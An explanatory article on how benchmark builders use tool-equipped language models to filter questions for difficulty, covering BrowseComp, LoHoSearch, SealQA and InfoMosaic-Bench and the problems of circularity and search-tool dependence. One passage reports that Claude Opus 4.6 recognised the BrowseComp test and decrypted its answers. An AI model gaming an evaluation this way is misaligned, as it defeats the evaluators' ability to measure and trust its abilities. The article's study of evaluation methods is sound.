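# Selecting hard benchmark questions with language models that have search and domain tools

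## How a model with tools is used to filter questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to compare language models. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are models that work in several steps, choosing tool calls (such as a web search, a database query or a program run) and reading the results. To find questions hard enough for agents, benchmark builders now often have a language model try each candidate question before they accept it. The model works first with no tools, then perhaps with web search, then with a domain tool, a specialist resource such as a clinical trial register or a physics solver. If the model succeeds too early, the builders discard the question. The setting in which it first succeeds often becomes the question's difficulty tier, such as easy or hard.

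Benchmark builders filter questions this way because many questions meant to test tool use don't require any tools. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes early question sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA as answerable with a single lookup or from what a model learned in training. Harder sets have the same problem. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran recent models without tools on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, and MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of them right in at least one of four attempts. Across 24 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the figure averaged 38.9%. Counting the best of four attempts is generous, since one lucky guess is enough, but people cite these benchmarks as evidence of search ability.

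In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), six models without tools solved on average 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. The range is deliberate, because the tasks test whether an agent can tell when a tool is unnecessary. On a benchmark meant to measure multi-step tool use, however, a correct answer to one of those easy tasks would not show that a model has that ability.

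### Forerunners

Researchers used models to pick hard test items before agents existed. *SWAG* (2018) gave a model a video caption and four possible next sentences, one real and three machine-written. The researchers chose the wrong endings by a method they called adversarial filtering. A language model first writes many more wrong endings than are needed. The researchers then split the data at random and train classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other part, they replace the generated endings that the classifiers spot easily. They repeat this until the classifiers stop getting worse, and people then remove any wrong endings that look plausible. The filter in *SWAG* combined four simple models of writing style, and its accuracy fell from 60% to close to chance.

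People scored 88% on SWAG and the best models under 60%, but BERT, a larger pretrained model, soon passed 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that much of BERT's success came from picking up traces of machine writing that the older classifiers had missed. BERT still scored 74.8% when they deleted the caption and showed it only the endings. They then rebuilt the dataset with a better text generator and used BERT-Large as the filter. People scored 95.6% on the new version and BERT-Large 47.3%. An older system that had scored 59% on SWAG dropped to 33.3%. Filtering with a stronger model thus made the questions hard for weaker models too, whereas SWAG's weaker filters had done little to make its questions hard for BERT.

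GPQA introduced tools to question filtering, but with people in place of the models used now. Its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry were written by domain experts. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent over 30 minutes per question on average and reached 34%, against 65% for experts. The best-known subset, the 198-question Diamond set, contains only questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Current filters use the same rule, keeping questions that are answered incorrectly with a weaker resource but correctly with a stronger one.

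GPQA's questions were filtered by whether human non-experts failed them, which did not reliably predict what models would later find hard. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond set when GPQA came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

### The procedure and its notation

*Backtrader-Bench* (Zhao and Raissi, 2026) uses one of the simplest model-based filters. Its questions concern backtesting, which means testing a trading strategy on past prices. A generator model writes each question along with code that computes the reference answer. If the code fails, the pipeline discards the question. Otherwise it converts the question to multiple choice with four options and gives it to GPT-5.4 without tools. If GPT-5.4 answers correctly, the question counts as too easy. If not, GPT-5.4 tries again and can now write and run code, and the question is kept if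 this second answer is correct. People review any question GPT-5.4 fails both times to decide whether it is hard or malformed. Of 98 well-formed questions, GPT-5.4 solved 60 without tools and the other 38 with them, so there were none left for people to review.

The general procedure has the same steps: propose candidates, try them in each tool setting, grade the answers, apply a threshold and send the remainder to people. A tool setting here includes the limits on calls and time, not only the list of tools. Write the settings from weakest to strongest as T0, T1, …, Tn, where T0 is usually closed-book. The screening model, whose success or failure decides a question's fate, makes k attempts at question q in setting Ti. Its solve rate s(q, Ti) is the share of those attempts that match the reference answer, and it *solves* q at Ti if s(q, Ti) ≥ τ for some threshold τ. Then:

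- Keep q if s(q, Ti) < τ and s(q, Tj) ≥ τ, for a chosen weaker setting Ti and stronger setting Tj.
- The tier of q is the smallest i for which s(q, Ti) ≥ τ.
- If no setting reaches τ, q has no tier and goes to people.

Benchmark builders have no common name for this. Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) call theirs a "verification cascade" in *DRBENCHER*, and others use "gates" or "multi-stage filtering". "Tool hierarchy" is an informal description of the ordered settings.

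The values of k and τ affect how often a question passes the filter by chance. Suppose a model can only guess on a four-option question, with or without tools. With one attempt per setting, the probability that it fails at T0 and succeeds at T1 is 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%, and the question then enters the benchmark as one that needs tools. Requiring two correct answers out of three in each setting lowers this probability to about 13%, which is still not negligible.

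Some benchmark builders test questions on several models, whether or not they also run one model repeatedly. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, gave 1,604 questions to three models closed-book and removed the 190 that at least two of them answered correctly. *ARCH-B* (2026) gave 2,200 candidate questions to four models and kept those that at most two answered correctly, which left 1,013 for manual review. Of these, 610 were answered correctly by exactly two models, so requiring at least three to fail would have left 403.

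A bigger disagreement, about the upper end, is whether a question qualifies when the model fails every attempt or only if it also succeeds at least once. *SearchArt* (2026) argues for requiring a success because a question may go unsolved when it is ambiguous, lacks supporting evidence, has several acceptable answers or comes with a wrong reference answer. One success out of N attempts with tools is some evidence that a path to the reference answer exists, while zero successes don't show whether the question is hard or flawed. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) give empirical support for this worry in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four older language datasets with each of 18 models and found that the filter tended to favour examples on which human annotators disagreed.

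*OpenSeeker* (2026) and *REDSearcher* (2026), which produce training questions for search agents rather than benchmark questions, both require a failed attempt at each question and then a successful one, but they test success differently. OpenSeeker gives the model all the source material and requires the right answer, which tests whether the question is coherent but not whether anyone could find the material. REDSearcher checks that the answer appears in the snippets of the top 50 search results, then requires an agent to succeed at least once in repeated runs.

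DRBENCHER instead discards questions that its screening model solves with a browser, domain tools and a Python interpreter, after first discarding those it solves closed-book. The questions ask an agent to identify an unnamed entity, look up some of its properties and calculate with them. This filter gives harder questions, and the best frontier model that Lee and colleagues tested scored only 20%. But it doesn't show that the remaining questions are answerable, so earlier automatic checks and people have to establish that. Their human annotators judged 76% of the question-answer pairs valid.

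All of these rules assume that a stronger setting solves every question a weaker one does, though builders rarely state this. If S0 is the set of questions solved at T0, S1 the set solved at T1 and so on, the assumption is that S0 ⊆ S1 ⊆ … ⊆ Sn. A question's tier is then enough to tell which settings solve it. If the assumption is false, the model may solve a "tier 0" question at T0 but get it wrong once it starts searching.

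There is good reason to doubt this assumption. *LiveBrowseComp* let six models search a document library from which every document supporting the right answer had been removed. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search, again counting the best of four attempts. This setup is harsh and artificial, and ordinary search helps on average. But the assumption is about each question, and real searches also sometimes return only documents that are related but don't support the right answer.

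Randomness also makes a stronger setup miss some questions that a weaker one solves. In *ToolGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 without tools on 256 questions, once with reasoning off and once at medium effort. It solved 49 with reasoning off and 121 at medium effort, but the 121 did not include all of the 49.

Most pipelines run the tool settings in sequence and drop a question as soon as the model answers it correctly, so they cannot detect cases where the model would have got it wrong with more tools.

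### What "judge" can mean

Papers in this area use "judge" loosely, so it helps to distinguish three roles. The screening model answers the candidate question without rating it. A rating judge reads the question and only estimates how hard or suitable it is. A grading judge compares a given answer with the reference answer. *Search Self-play* (2025) includes a grading prompt with the outputs "Correct" and "Wrong", and a rating prompt with a difficulty scale from 1 to 5.

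*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a judge as a model that takes one or more candidates and returns scores, a ranking or a selection. Rating and grading fit that definition, but screening doesn't really, because the model returns an answer and the builders use a threshold to select questions. Giving the screening model tools doesn't change this. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "agent-as-a-judge" for evaluators that gather evidence or run checks before reaching a verdict, and excludes agents that merely carry out tasks.

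Models that rate difficulty can be badly calibrated. *QuantumBench* (2025) had a GPT-5 model label the difficulty of its physics questions, and the model rated them harder than human experts did, possibly because long descriptions and many equations make an elementary problem look advanced. Jung and Jung (2025) add in *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* that such ratings are sensitive to the prompt and drift when the judge model is updated.

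If a grading judge marks a correct closed-book answer as wrong, an easy question enters the benchmark as a hard one. *AgentJudgeBench* found that model judges of agents' tool calls reached at most 77–82% accuracy on hard queries when they had no ground truth. A grading judge in a filter has the reference answer, so its job should be easier, but in the same tests, giving judges the ground truth sometimes made them worse. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but models can get them right by guessing.

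### Ten questions, two screening models

A made-up example shows how much the selected questions depend on the choice of screening model. It has ten candidate questions and three tool settings: T0 is closed-book, T1 allows a single search, and T2 allows repeated search plus a domain tool. The builders keep a question if the screening model fails at T1 and succeeds at T2. The table gives results in the order T0, T1, T2, with "+" for solved and "–" for not solved.

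| Question | Model A | Tier | Kept | Model B | Tier | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + | 0 | no | + + + | 0 | no |
| 2 | + + + | 0 | no | – + + | 1 | no |
| 3 | + – + | 0 | yes | + + + | 0 | no |
| 4 | – + + | 1 | no | – – + | 2 | yes |
| 5 | – + + | 1 | no | – + + | 1 | no |
| 6 | – – + | 2 | yes | – + + | 1 | no |
| 7 | – – + | 2 | yes | + + + | 0 | no |
| 8 | – – + | 2 | yes | – – + | 2 | yes |
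| 9 | – – – | none | to people | – – + | 2 | yes |
| 10 | – – – | none | to people | – – – | none | to people |

With A as the screening model, the benchmark consists of questions 3, 6, 7 and 8. With B, it consists of questions 4, 8 and 9. Only question 8 is in both, and half of the ten questions change tier or gain one. The rule keeps question 3, the awkward case from above, as a hard question even though A can answer it from memory, because A gets it wrong after one search and right again with better tools.

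At T1, B gets six of the ten questions right and A gets four. On A's benchmark, B gets three of four right and A gets none. A scores higher on B's benchmark, where it gets one of three right and B gets none.

This happened with Backtrader-Bench. GPT-5.4 had failed all 38 of the kept questions without tools. When Zhao and Raissi gave the same questions to other models, still without tools, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 60.5% of them. Those two models therefore didn't need code execution for most of the questions, although GPT-5.4 had needed it for all of them. Zhao and Raissi also conclude that difficulty here is relative to the model that did the filtering.

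### Circularity

A benchmark result is circular to the extent that it follows from how the builders selected the questions. In the crudest case, the result only restates the rule for admitting questions. On the four questions in the table that were selected using model A, domain tools appear to raise that model's score from 0% at T1 to 100% at T2, but over all ten candidates the score rises from 40% to 80%. *RECON* reports closed-book scores for the three models that did its filtering and openly warns that these scores are biased downward "by construction".

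Scores from models outside the filter are more informative than scores from models used in it, because the selection doesn't force them to be low. All 11 models that Zhao and Raissi tested without tools scored lower on the filtered questions than on an earlier set built from templates, and Grok 4.3 fell from 59.3% to 21.1%. Zhao and Raissi read this as confirmation that the filter works. They may well be right, but the two sets of questions were also produced differently. A cleaner test would compare scores on the 38 kept questions with scores on the full 98.

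Circularity can also arise when a benchmark compares models that helped select its questions. Requiring the screening model to fail at Ti lowers its score in that setting, and requiring it to succeed at Tj raises its score in the other. Phang and colleagues found that models sharing a base model with the filter also did much worse on the filtered set, and that the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. BERT-Large was the filter for HellaSwag but still came first among the models Zellers and colleagues tested, presumably because it was so far ahead to begin with. Zhang and colleagues say that their question pool is not designed to rank the agents that helped define it.

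Errors are hardest to detect when the same tools are used to write, filter and answer the questions. An error in the tool then becomes an error in the reference answer, and every agent that uses the tool will give the same wrong answer. DRBENCHER comes close to this. One model, gpt-oss-120b, writes and screens the questions and grades the answers, and the reference answers rely on values from specialist databases and Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. One of the automatic checks recomputes each reference answer from the same stored values, so it cannot detect outdated ones. Lee and colleagues trace 35% of all the errors their human annotators found to outdated database entries. On these questions, the grader marks an agent correct for using the outdated entry and wrong for finding the current figure elsewhere.

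## BrowseComp and LoHoSearch: filtering out what a search can find

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025, and most newer search benchmarks reuse its questions or are compared with it. People wrote its 1,266 questions by starting with a fact, such as the name of a school, and adding conditions until only that fact seemed to fit. An answer is quick to check, but finding it from the conditions may require looking through a large part of the web.

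The writers then had to show that the question was hard. According to *LakeQA* (2026), they ran up to five simple search-engine queries and confirmed that none directly revealed the answer. They also confirmed that leading models failed. *LakeQA* gives GPT-4 and OpenAI's Deep Research agent as examples, while *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists ChatGPT with and without browsing and an early version of Deep Research. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

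BrowseComp therefore requires that a question defeat models working closed-book, single searches, and an agent that searches repeatedly, but it never requires that a model answer the question correctly. Writing the question backwards from its answer partly makes up for this, because the reference answer is sure to fit the conditions. Another answer may fit them too, and only the writers' own checking guards against that.

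BrowseComp soon stopped being hard for models. Its questions had to be ones that an early version of Deep Research failed, yet Deep Research scored 51.5% when the benchmark came out, according to *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *SearchArt* lists scores of 54.9% for GPT-5, 65.8% for GPT-5.2, 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *LoHoSearch* reports that the strongest models were above 90% by May 2026. People did much worse in tests for *LiveBrowseComp*, where annotators solved 30% of the questions even though they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

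Some of this rise may come from access to the benchmark's answers rather than better searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers leak onto the public web through papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent's searches can find them. A search that found nothing in 2025 may therefore find the answer now. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 also recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

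### How LoHoSearch builds its questions

Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan think BrowseComp became easy because people wrote its questions. Writers choose subjects they know, which tend to be well known to others too, and they can't see how many other things would fit a given condition. To check this, Zhao and colleagues compared the unnamed people, places or works that an agent has to identify on the way to the answer in BrowseComp and LoHoSearch. Those in BrowseComp had considerably more incoming links on Wikipedia.

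Their own pipeline starts from a graph of the whole English Wikipedia. Each page is an entity and each hyperlink an edge, which gives about 7.62 million entities and 265 million edges. Every entity has a type, taken from Wikidata, and a popularity, which is its number of incoming links. If entity A links to entity B, the *search space* of that link is

S(A → B) = {e : e has the same type as A, and e links to B}.

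Suppose A is an album whose page links to a certain producer. The search space is every album whose page links to that producer, and an agent that knows only that A is one of these albums has to choose among all of them.

The pipeline then picks small groups of linked entities, in two shapes. In the first, a tree, the answer is an obscure entity with links to three intermediate entities, each of which has one or two further links. Every link must have a search space of more than three candidates. The three links from the answer must together leave exactly one candidate, while any two of them must leave more than one, so no clue is redundant. For the second shape, the pipeline starts from an obscure answer and adds entities until the group has at most ten, including the answer, preferring those with the most links to the entities already chosen. The clues then depend on each other, sometimes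 in loops, so an agent can't divide the question into separate parts. An exhaustive search of the graph checks that no other set of entities has the same types and links.

DeepSeek-V3.2 turns each group of links into a question. It first writes an indirect description of every link, based on the Wikipedia page. In one published example, a clue about an album refers to its producer's study of social work as the study of a discipline built on individual casework, group work and community work. The pipeline rejects descriptions that a search engine can locate directly or that a language model can guess, and it tests descriptions of the same entity both separately and together. DeepSeek-V3.2 then combines the descriptions into a question that leaves out the names. An automatic check compares the question with the original group of links, and a search agent confirms that the reference answer meets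 every condition.

The finished questions go through three more filters:

- **Uniqueness.** Several search agents of different strength try each question. If one of them finds a different answer that meets all the conditions, the pipeline drops the question.
- **Difficulty.** A search agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 tries each question several times, and the pipeline drops those it answers correctly across multiple trials. Zhao and colleagues give neither the number of attempts nor the threshold.
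- **Human review.** Annotators passed 75.5% of the remaining questions as they stood, reworded 22.3% and discarded 2.2%. That left 544, so only about a dozen fell at this stage.

The uniqueness filter is probably weakest on the hardest questions. It works only if some agent finds another valid answer, and on these questions agents seldom find anything that fits. The earlier graph check doesn't fully make up for this because it covers only hyperlinks, and an entity without the right link may still match a vague description. The annotators confirmed a single answer for 70.8% of the questions. For the other 29.2%, or about 159, they found no alternative but couldn't rule one out.

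Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that the questions are complex. It is also a reason to suspect that some answers marked wrong are right.

### A filter and a test model from the same line

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models on LoHoSearch, with 34.74%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with 15.99%, and MiniMax M2.5 came last with 2.29%. Zhao and colleagues compared the benchmark with BrowseComp using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 58.84% on BrowseComp and 10.02% on LoHoSearch. When it answered correctly, it made a mean of 35 tool calls on BrowseComp and 61 on LoHoSearch, with medians of 26 and 59.

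DeepSeek-V4-Flash belongs to the same model line as DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the questions and filtered out the ones that were too easy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one model for the filter may introduce "family-specific bias". If the two models tend to succeed on the same questions, the filter removed many that V4-Flash would have solved.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. In the tests for *LiveBrowseComp*, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 51.4% on BrowseComp. If that 51.4% of the questions were removed, and V4-Flash solved everything V3.2 solves, V4-Flash's remaining correct answers would make up 7.4% of the original benchmark and the remaining questions 48.6%, for a score of about 15%. This is an extreme case, because the two scores come from different test setups, an average score isn't the share of questions a model solves repeatedly,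 and V4-Flash surely doesn't solve everything V3.2 solves. Still, filtering with a model from the same line could account for most of the drop from 58.84% to 10.02%, even if the graph added no difficulty.

The two benchmarks also filtered their questions with models from different times. BrowseComp accepted only questions that models from early 2025 or before failed to answer, and LoHoSearch accepted only questions that a much stronger search agent failed to answer. A 2026 model would probably score lower on LoHoSearch even if people had written both sets in the same way.

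Other models' scores show that the difficulty isn't specific to DeepSeek. The table compares their LoHoSearch scores with the BrowseComp scores that *LiveBrowseComp* reports. The setups differ, so only large differences between the scores are meaningful.

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LoHoSearch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 68.0 | 12.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 13.32 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 15.53 |
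| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 15.99 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 2.29 |

All five scores fall by at least 45 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't appear to be affected more than the rest, and it has the highest LoHoSearch score of the five even though service failures and refusals may have lowered it. This is some evidence against a large penalty for models related to the filter, like the one Phang and colleagues found on older datasets. It isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the questions. A newer DeepSeek model might find its indirect descriptions easier to interpret, which could hide a penalty from the filter.

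The increase in tool calls has a similar problem. It was measured only on correct answers, and V4-Flash got about 55 of the 544 questions right in a typical run. The filter had removed the questions V3.2 solved repeatedly, which probably had short search paths, so some increase was to be expected.

There is better evidence that question structure matters. V4-Flash solved 11.89% of the tree questions and 8.01% of the more tangled ones, though both had passed through the same filter. To measure how much difficulty the filter adds, Zhao and colleagues could report V4-Flash's score on the unfiltered questions or repeat the filtering with a model from another family. They say they plan to use more varied models in future versions.

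V4-Flash answered 9.3% of the questions correctly with a single try, but with 16 tries per question it answered 38.3% correctly at least once. So a search can reach the reference answer on more than a third of the benchmark, and a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a question.

### SealQA: rewriting until the models fail

In LoHoSearch, a model writes the questions and a model discards the easy ones. For *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), six researchers spent eight months writing questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. They revised each question until several models failed on it repeatedly.

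For its core set, Seal-0, SealQA tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both and Llama-4-Scout, with and without browsing. It kept a question only if every model failed across all 10 to 15 attempts, which left 111 questions. Seal-Hard, a larger set of 254 questions, adds difficult ones that did not meet this standard.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Pham and colleagues say how many attempts they required, so readers can calculate how strict the rule is. A question that a model solves 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of remaining unsolved after ten independent attempts and about a 21% chance after fifteen. Using several models makes the rule stricter, but less so if the models tend to fail on the same questions.

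Rewriting also selects more aggressively than discarding, which can only choose among existing candidates. A writer who sees each failure can keep changing the question until it hits a weakness of those particular models. That weakness may be general, such as trusting the first search result, or a quirk of 2025 chat models. However, the writer knows the answer and has to cite pages that support it. At least two graduate-level reviewers and then an expert also checked each question, which is more scrutiny than an automatic pipeline provides by itself.

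The four OpenAI models in the filter score 0.0% on Seal-0, as the rule requires. Among models outside the filter, OpenAI's o3 scored 14.4%, and GPT-5 scored 43.2% with search and 15.3% without. GPT-5 had the best score even though OpenAI also developed four of the five filter models, so sharing a developer with them doesn't guarantee a poor result. However, Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after releasing the questions and warn that they couldn't stop it from finding them online.

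BrowseComp had good reason to test models both with and without browsing. On Seal-Hard, DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4% without search and 11.0% with Google results in its prompt. Screening questions with DeepSeek-R1 only with search would have kept questions that it could answer from memory. LoHoSearch's difficulty filter tests only a model with search and relies on the earlier checks of individual clues to catch what a model can guess.

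### What the search tool lets through

An agent can fail because a question is hard or because its search tool can't reach the page it needs. BrowseComp, LoHoSearch and Seal-0 require models to fail but don't require any to succeed, so a question with an unreachable source can stay in and count as hard. If the builders also require at least one model to succeed, that question drops out, but the benchmark then contains only questions whose sources one search provider could find at the time. This gives an advantage to agents that use the same provider.

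Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that explicitly accounts for the search tool. The questions were for training Beam, an open-weight model, not for a benchmark. Reflection dropped questions that a model could answer without search, and also those whose solution depended on websites its search tool couldn't access. Some pages were missing from the provider's index, and others were indexed but behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors.

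Another of Reflection's rules keeps a question if a strong model's solve rate is at least 12.5 percentage points above a weak model's, or if the weak model never solves it. The second condition also keeps questions that neither model solves, which makes the separate check for reachable pages more important. Without that check, a question whose pages can't be reached would look like a very hard one.

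All of this is sensible for training, since an agent learns little from a question it has no way of answering. Some of the questions came from the public OpenSeeker set, and a developer using another search provider would have kept different ones. If a benchmark builder used the same procedure, gaps in one company's index would partly determine which questions counted as good.

The search tool can greatly affect which questions survive the filter. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents a fixed collection of 100,195 documents and changed only the program that searches it. They compared BM25, which matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which uses a neural network to match meaning. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 14.58% of 830 BrowseComp questions with BM25, 35.42% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and 93.49% when it was given the supporting documents directly.

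If a builder had screened these questions with GPT-4.1, giving it one attempt at each, and kept the ones it failed, about 709 would have been left with BM25, about 536 with the neural search program and only 54 with the documents supplied. These questions are hard mostly because the pages are hard to find, so the choice of search program largely determines which ones a filter would keep.

The search tool can also change the order of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 with BM25, 19.04% to 15.54%, but lost to it with the neural program, 28.67% to 36.14%. The order also varies on the live web. *SearchArt*'s table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp, 85.9% to 82.7%, while GPT-5.4 led 72.1% to 67.0% in the tests for *LiveBrowseComp*. Those tests used a single search service, serper.dev, and none of the usual methods for managing a long context, so the search service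 is only one possible reason for the difference. *LiveBrowseComp* lists its reliance on serper.dev as a limitation, because the coverage of the index may explain part of a model's apparent search ability.

### A fixed collection and its cost

Chen and colleagues built their fixed collection so that every agent would search the same documents and later researchers could repeat the test. On the live web, pages appear and disappear, and search companies change their rankings without notice.

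OpenAI's o3 was given each BrowseComp question and its answer, and asked to list web pages that supported every clue. It provided no evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions. Another 137 were dropped because at least one page couldn't be downloaded, in some cases because o3 had made up the address. Fourteen university students then checked the remaining 1,005. If a clue lacked support, they had to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The checking took more than 400 hours and left 830 questions.

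To find distractors, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones and collected the pages that Google returned for them. The average question has about six supporting documents and 76 misleading ones.

The fixed version also lacks a third of BrowseComp's questions, and they are unlikely to be a random third. A question could be dropped because o3 failed to find evidence for it even when given the answer, or because a page didn't download. The fixed version therefore adds a second filter to BrowseComp's own, which favours questions that a 2025 search agent could document. But the remaining questions have much firmer support. People reviewed the 6.51% that GPT-4.1 got wrong when given the documents, and confirmed that the documents contained the answers.

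Searching 100,000 documents may also be easier than searching the web. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding general web pages to bring the collection to 9.8 million documents. With the neural search program, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.36% to 7.11% and Search-R1's from 10.36% to 8.33%. With BM25, both scores rose slightly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the larger collection doesn't change the comparison between systems, but they tested only two of the weakest agents, which made fewer than two searches per question in the main tests. A strong agent that searches more than 20 times might behave differently.

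Researchers still use the fixed version. *CORE* (2026) runs all 830 questions on the original collection. It also uses a later variant that runs BrowseComp-Plus questions on ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents assembled independently of the benchmark.

### Questions that stop needing search

A fixed collection doesn't help if the model already knows the answer. BrowseComp confirmed that ChatGPT without browsing failed on its questions. About a year later, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% closed-book, so it didn't need to search for the answers to a large share of the same questions.

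This doesn't show that the model had memorised the benchmark, because the closed-book instructions told models to make their best guess, and *LiveBrowseComp* points out that a model with broad general knowledge can solve questions it has never seen. Knowledge also affects how agents search. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model it analysed, more than half of the queries started from something in the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had found. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Guessing first and then checking is a reasonable way to search, but it means that a BrowseComp score combines what a model knows with how well it finds things out.

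LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions, each with at least one clue that was meant to be too recent for models to know, drawn from a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and the builders left out widely reported events. Reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded a question if they found any. Three annotators also tried each question, and the builders dropped the question if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

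Models only helped to look for rival answers. Four models tried each question eight times, and people checked the answers they proposed. No question was kept because a model failed it, so low scores here can't come from filtering for difficulty with a model, as they partly may on LoHoSearch.

Every model scored below 2% on the new questions without tools. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People did about equally well on both, at 31% and 30%, which suggests the new questions aren't harder to answer by searching. MiniMax M2.5, which had answered the most BrowseComp questions without search, fell from 60.4% to 28.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell only from 51.4% to 37.6% and overtook several models that had been well ahead.

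*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to the loss of prior knowledge, which probably explains most of it. The search service may also have contributed, because the models depended on serper.dev, which may cover new and obscure pages worse than the search engines the human annotators used.

The newest facts in the questions date from early 2026, and models trained since then may have learned some of them. The result of under 2% applies only to the models originally tested, so builders would have to repeat the closed-book test on each new model to know whether the questions still require a search.

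## InfoMosaic-Bench: keeping questions that web search alone cannot answer

The answers to BrowseComp and LoHoSearch questions are on the web but hard to find. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *InfoMosaic-Bench* from questions meant to require specialist sources as well as web search, such as a clinical trial register, a stock data service or a map program. The benchmark, first released in October 2025, has 621 questions in six domains and comes with 77 tools. The tools run on seven servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside data and programs.

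### How the pipeline builds a question

A model called the synthesizer starts from a seed, such as a Wikipedia page or a trial record, and proposes a scenario. It can't see the domain tools, so it sends instructions to another model, the executor, which chooses and calls the tools and returns the facts. In one example, the executor returns the distance and compass bearing from a village to a wildlife refuge. The synthesizer uses each reply to plan its next instruction, then combines the facts into a question with several conditions and one answer.

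Du and colleagues separate the synthesizer from the executor so that the synthesizer writes coherent questions without tailoring them to the quirks of particular tools. The separation also makes the questions much richer. Building a question took an average of 59.1 tool calls with an executor and 7.8 without one.

A question built like this may still be easy, because one condition can give the answer away. A model called the refiner therefore splits the question into its conditions and passes them to a verifier, which has only web search. If a condition leads straight to the answer, the refiner makes it vaguer, adds to it or merges it with another. This repeats until two things are true at once:

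- the verifier can't answer the question by web search, and
- no single condition is enough to determine the answer.

Automatic checks then remove questions that took too few tool calls to build, contain contradictions, or have an answer that doesn't follow exactly from the tool outputs. People review a sample of the remaining questions and correct or discard the bad ones.

The reference answer is therefore based on facts that the tools returned. But no agent has to answer the finished question with those tools, whereas Zhang and colleagues require this in ToolGate.

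### One question before and after

Du and colleagues list some questions with the facts they are based on. One multi-domain question asks for the stock symbol of a US-listed company, and the answer is EDIT, for Editas Medicine.

| Recorded fact | Condition in the question |
|---|---|
| Headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts | Headquarters in a US city known for its many universities |
| Revenue of about $4.658 million and a loss of about $0.92 per share in the first quarter of 2025 | Minimal revenue and a loss of slightly under a dollar per share early in the year |
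| Share price of $1.13 on 1 April 2025 and $2.51 on 31 July; six-month return of about 92% on 1 August | Share price more than doubled over a season in mid-2025; six-month return of around 80–100% by early August |
| Gene-editing treatments based on CRISPR | Treatments that directly edit DNA, for disorders caused by a single gene |

The intermediate drafts are missing, so readers can't tell which conditions the verifier found too revealing. But the reason for the vague wording is clear enough. A search for the exact revenue figure, or for "CRISPR" and "Cambridge", could quickly lead to the company.

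It's less clear that the final question needs a financial database. A model could list the gene-editing companies in Cambridge from memory and then check their share prices on public websites. The pipeline has no separate closed-book test that would catch a question like this.

Other questions depend much more on their tools. One asks for a landmark in Dalian, China, that is 31 minutes and 59 seconds on foot from a certain metro station and 12 minutes and 59 seconds by car from the main railway station. A map program calculates these times, and an ordinary web page is unlikely to list them. The times also depend on which program calculates them, and the driving time may change with traffic, so an agent that uses the same map service as the executor has an advantage.

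### How hard the verifier tried

The appendix lists GPT-5 as both planner and executor in the default pipeline and in the refinement stage, so the verifier was probably GPT-5 too. However, the appendix also describes a comparison in which GPT-5 replaces the executor, which is confusing because GPT-5 supposedly had that role already.

A diagram of the pipeline labels the executor "x 20" and the verifier "x 1" without explaining either label. They probably mean that the executor could make up to 20 tool calls per instruction and the verifier only one. If so, the verifier was much weaker than the agents that later took the test, which could each make up to 20 calls. When Du and colleagues varied the number of calls for the open-weight model GLM-4.5, its accuracy generally rose until about eight calls, so a verifier with one call would miss many questions that a longer search can answer.

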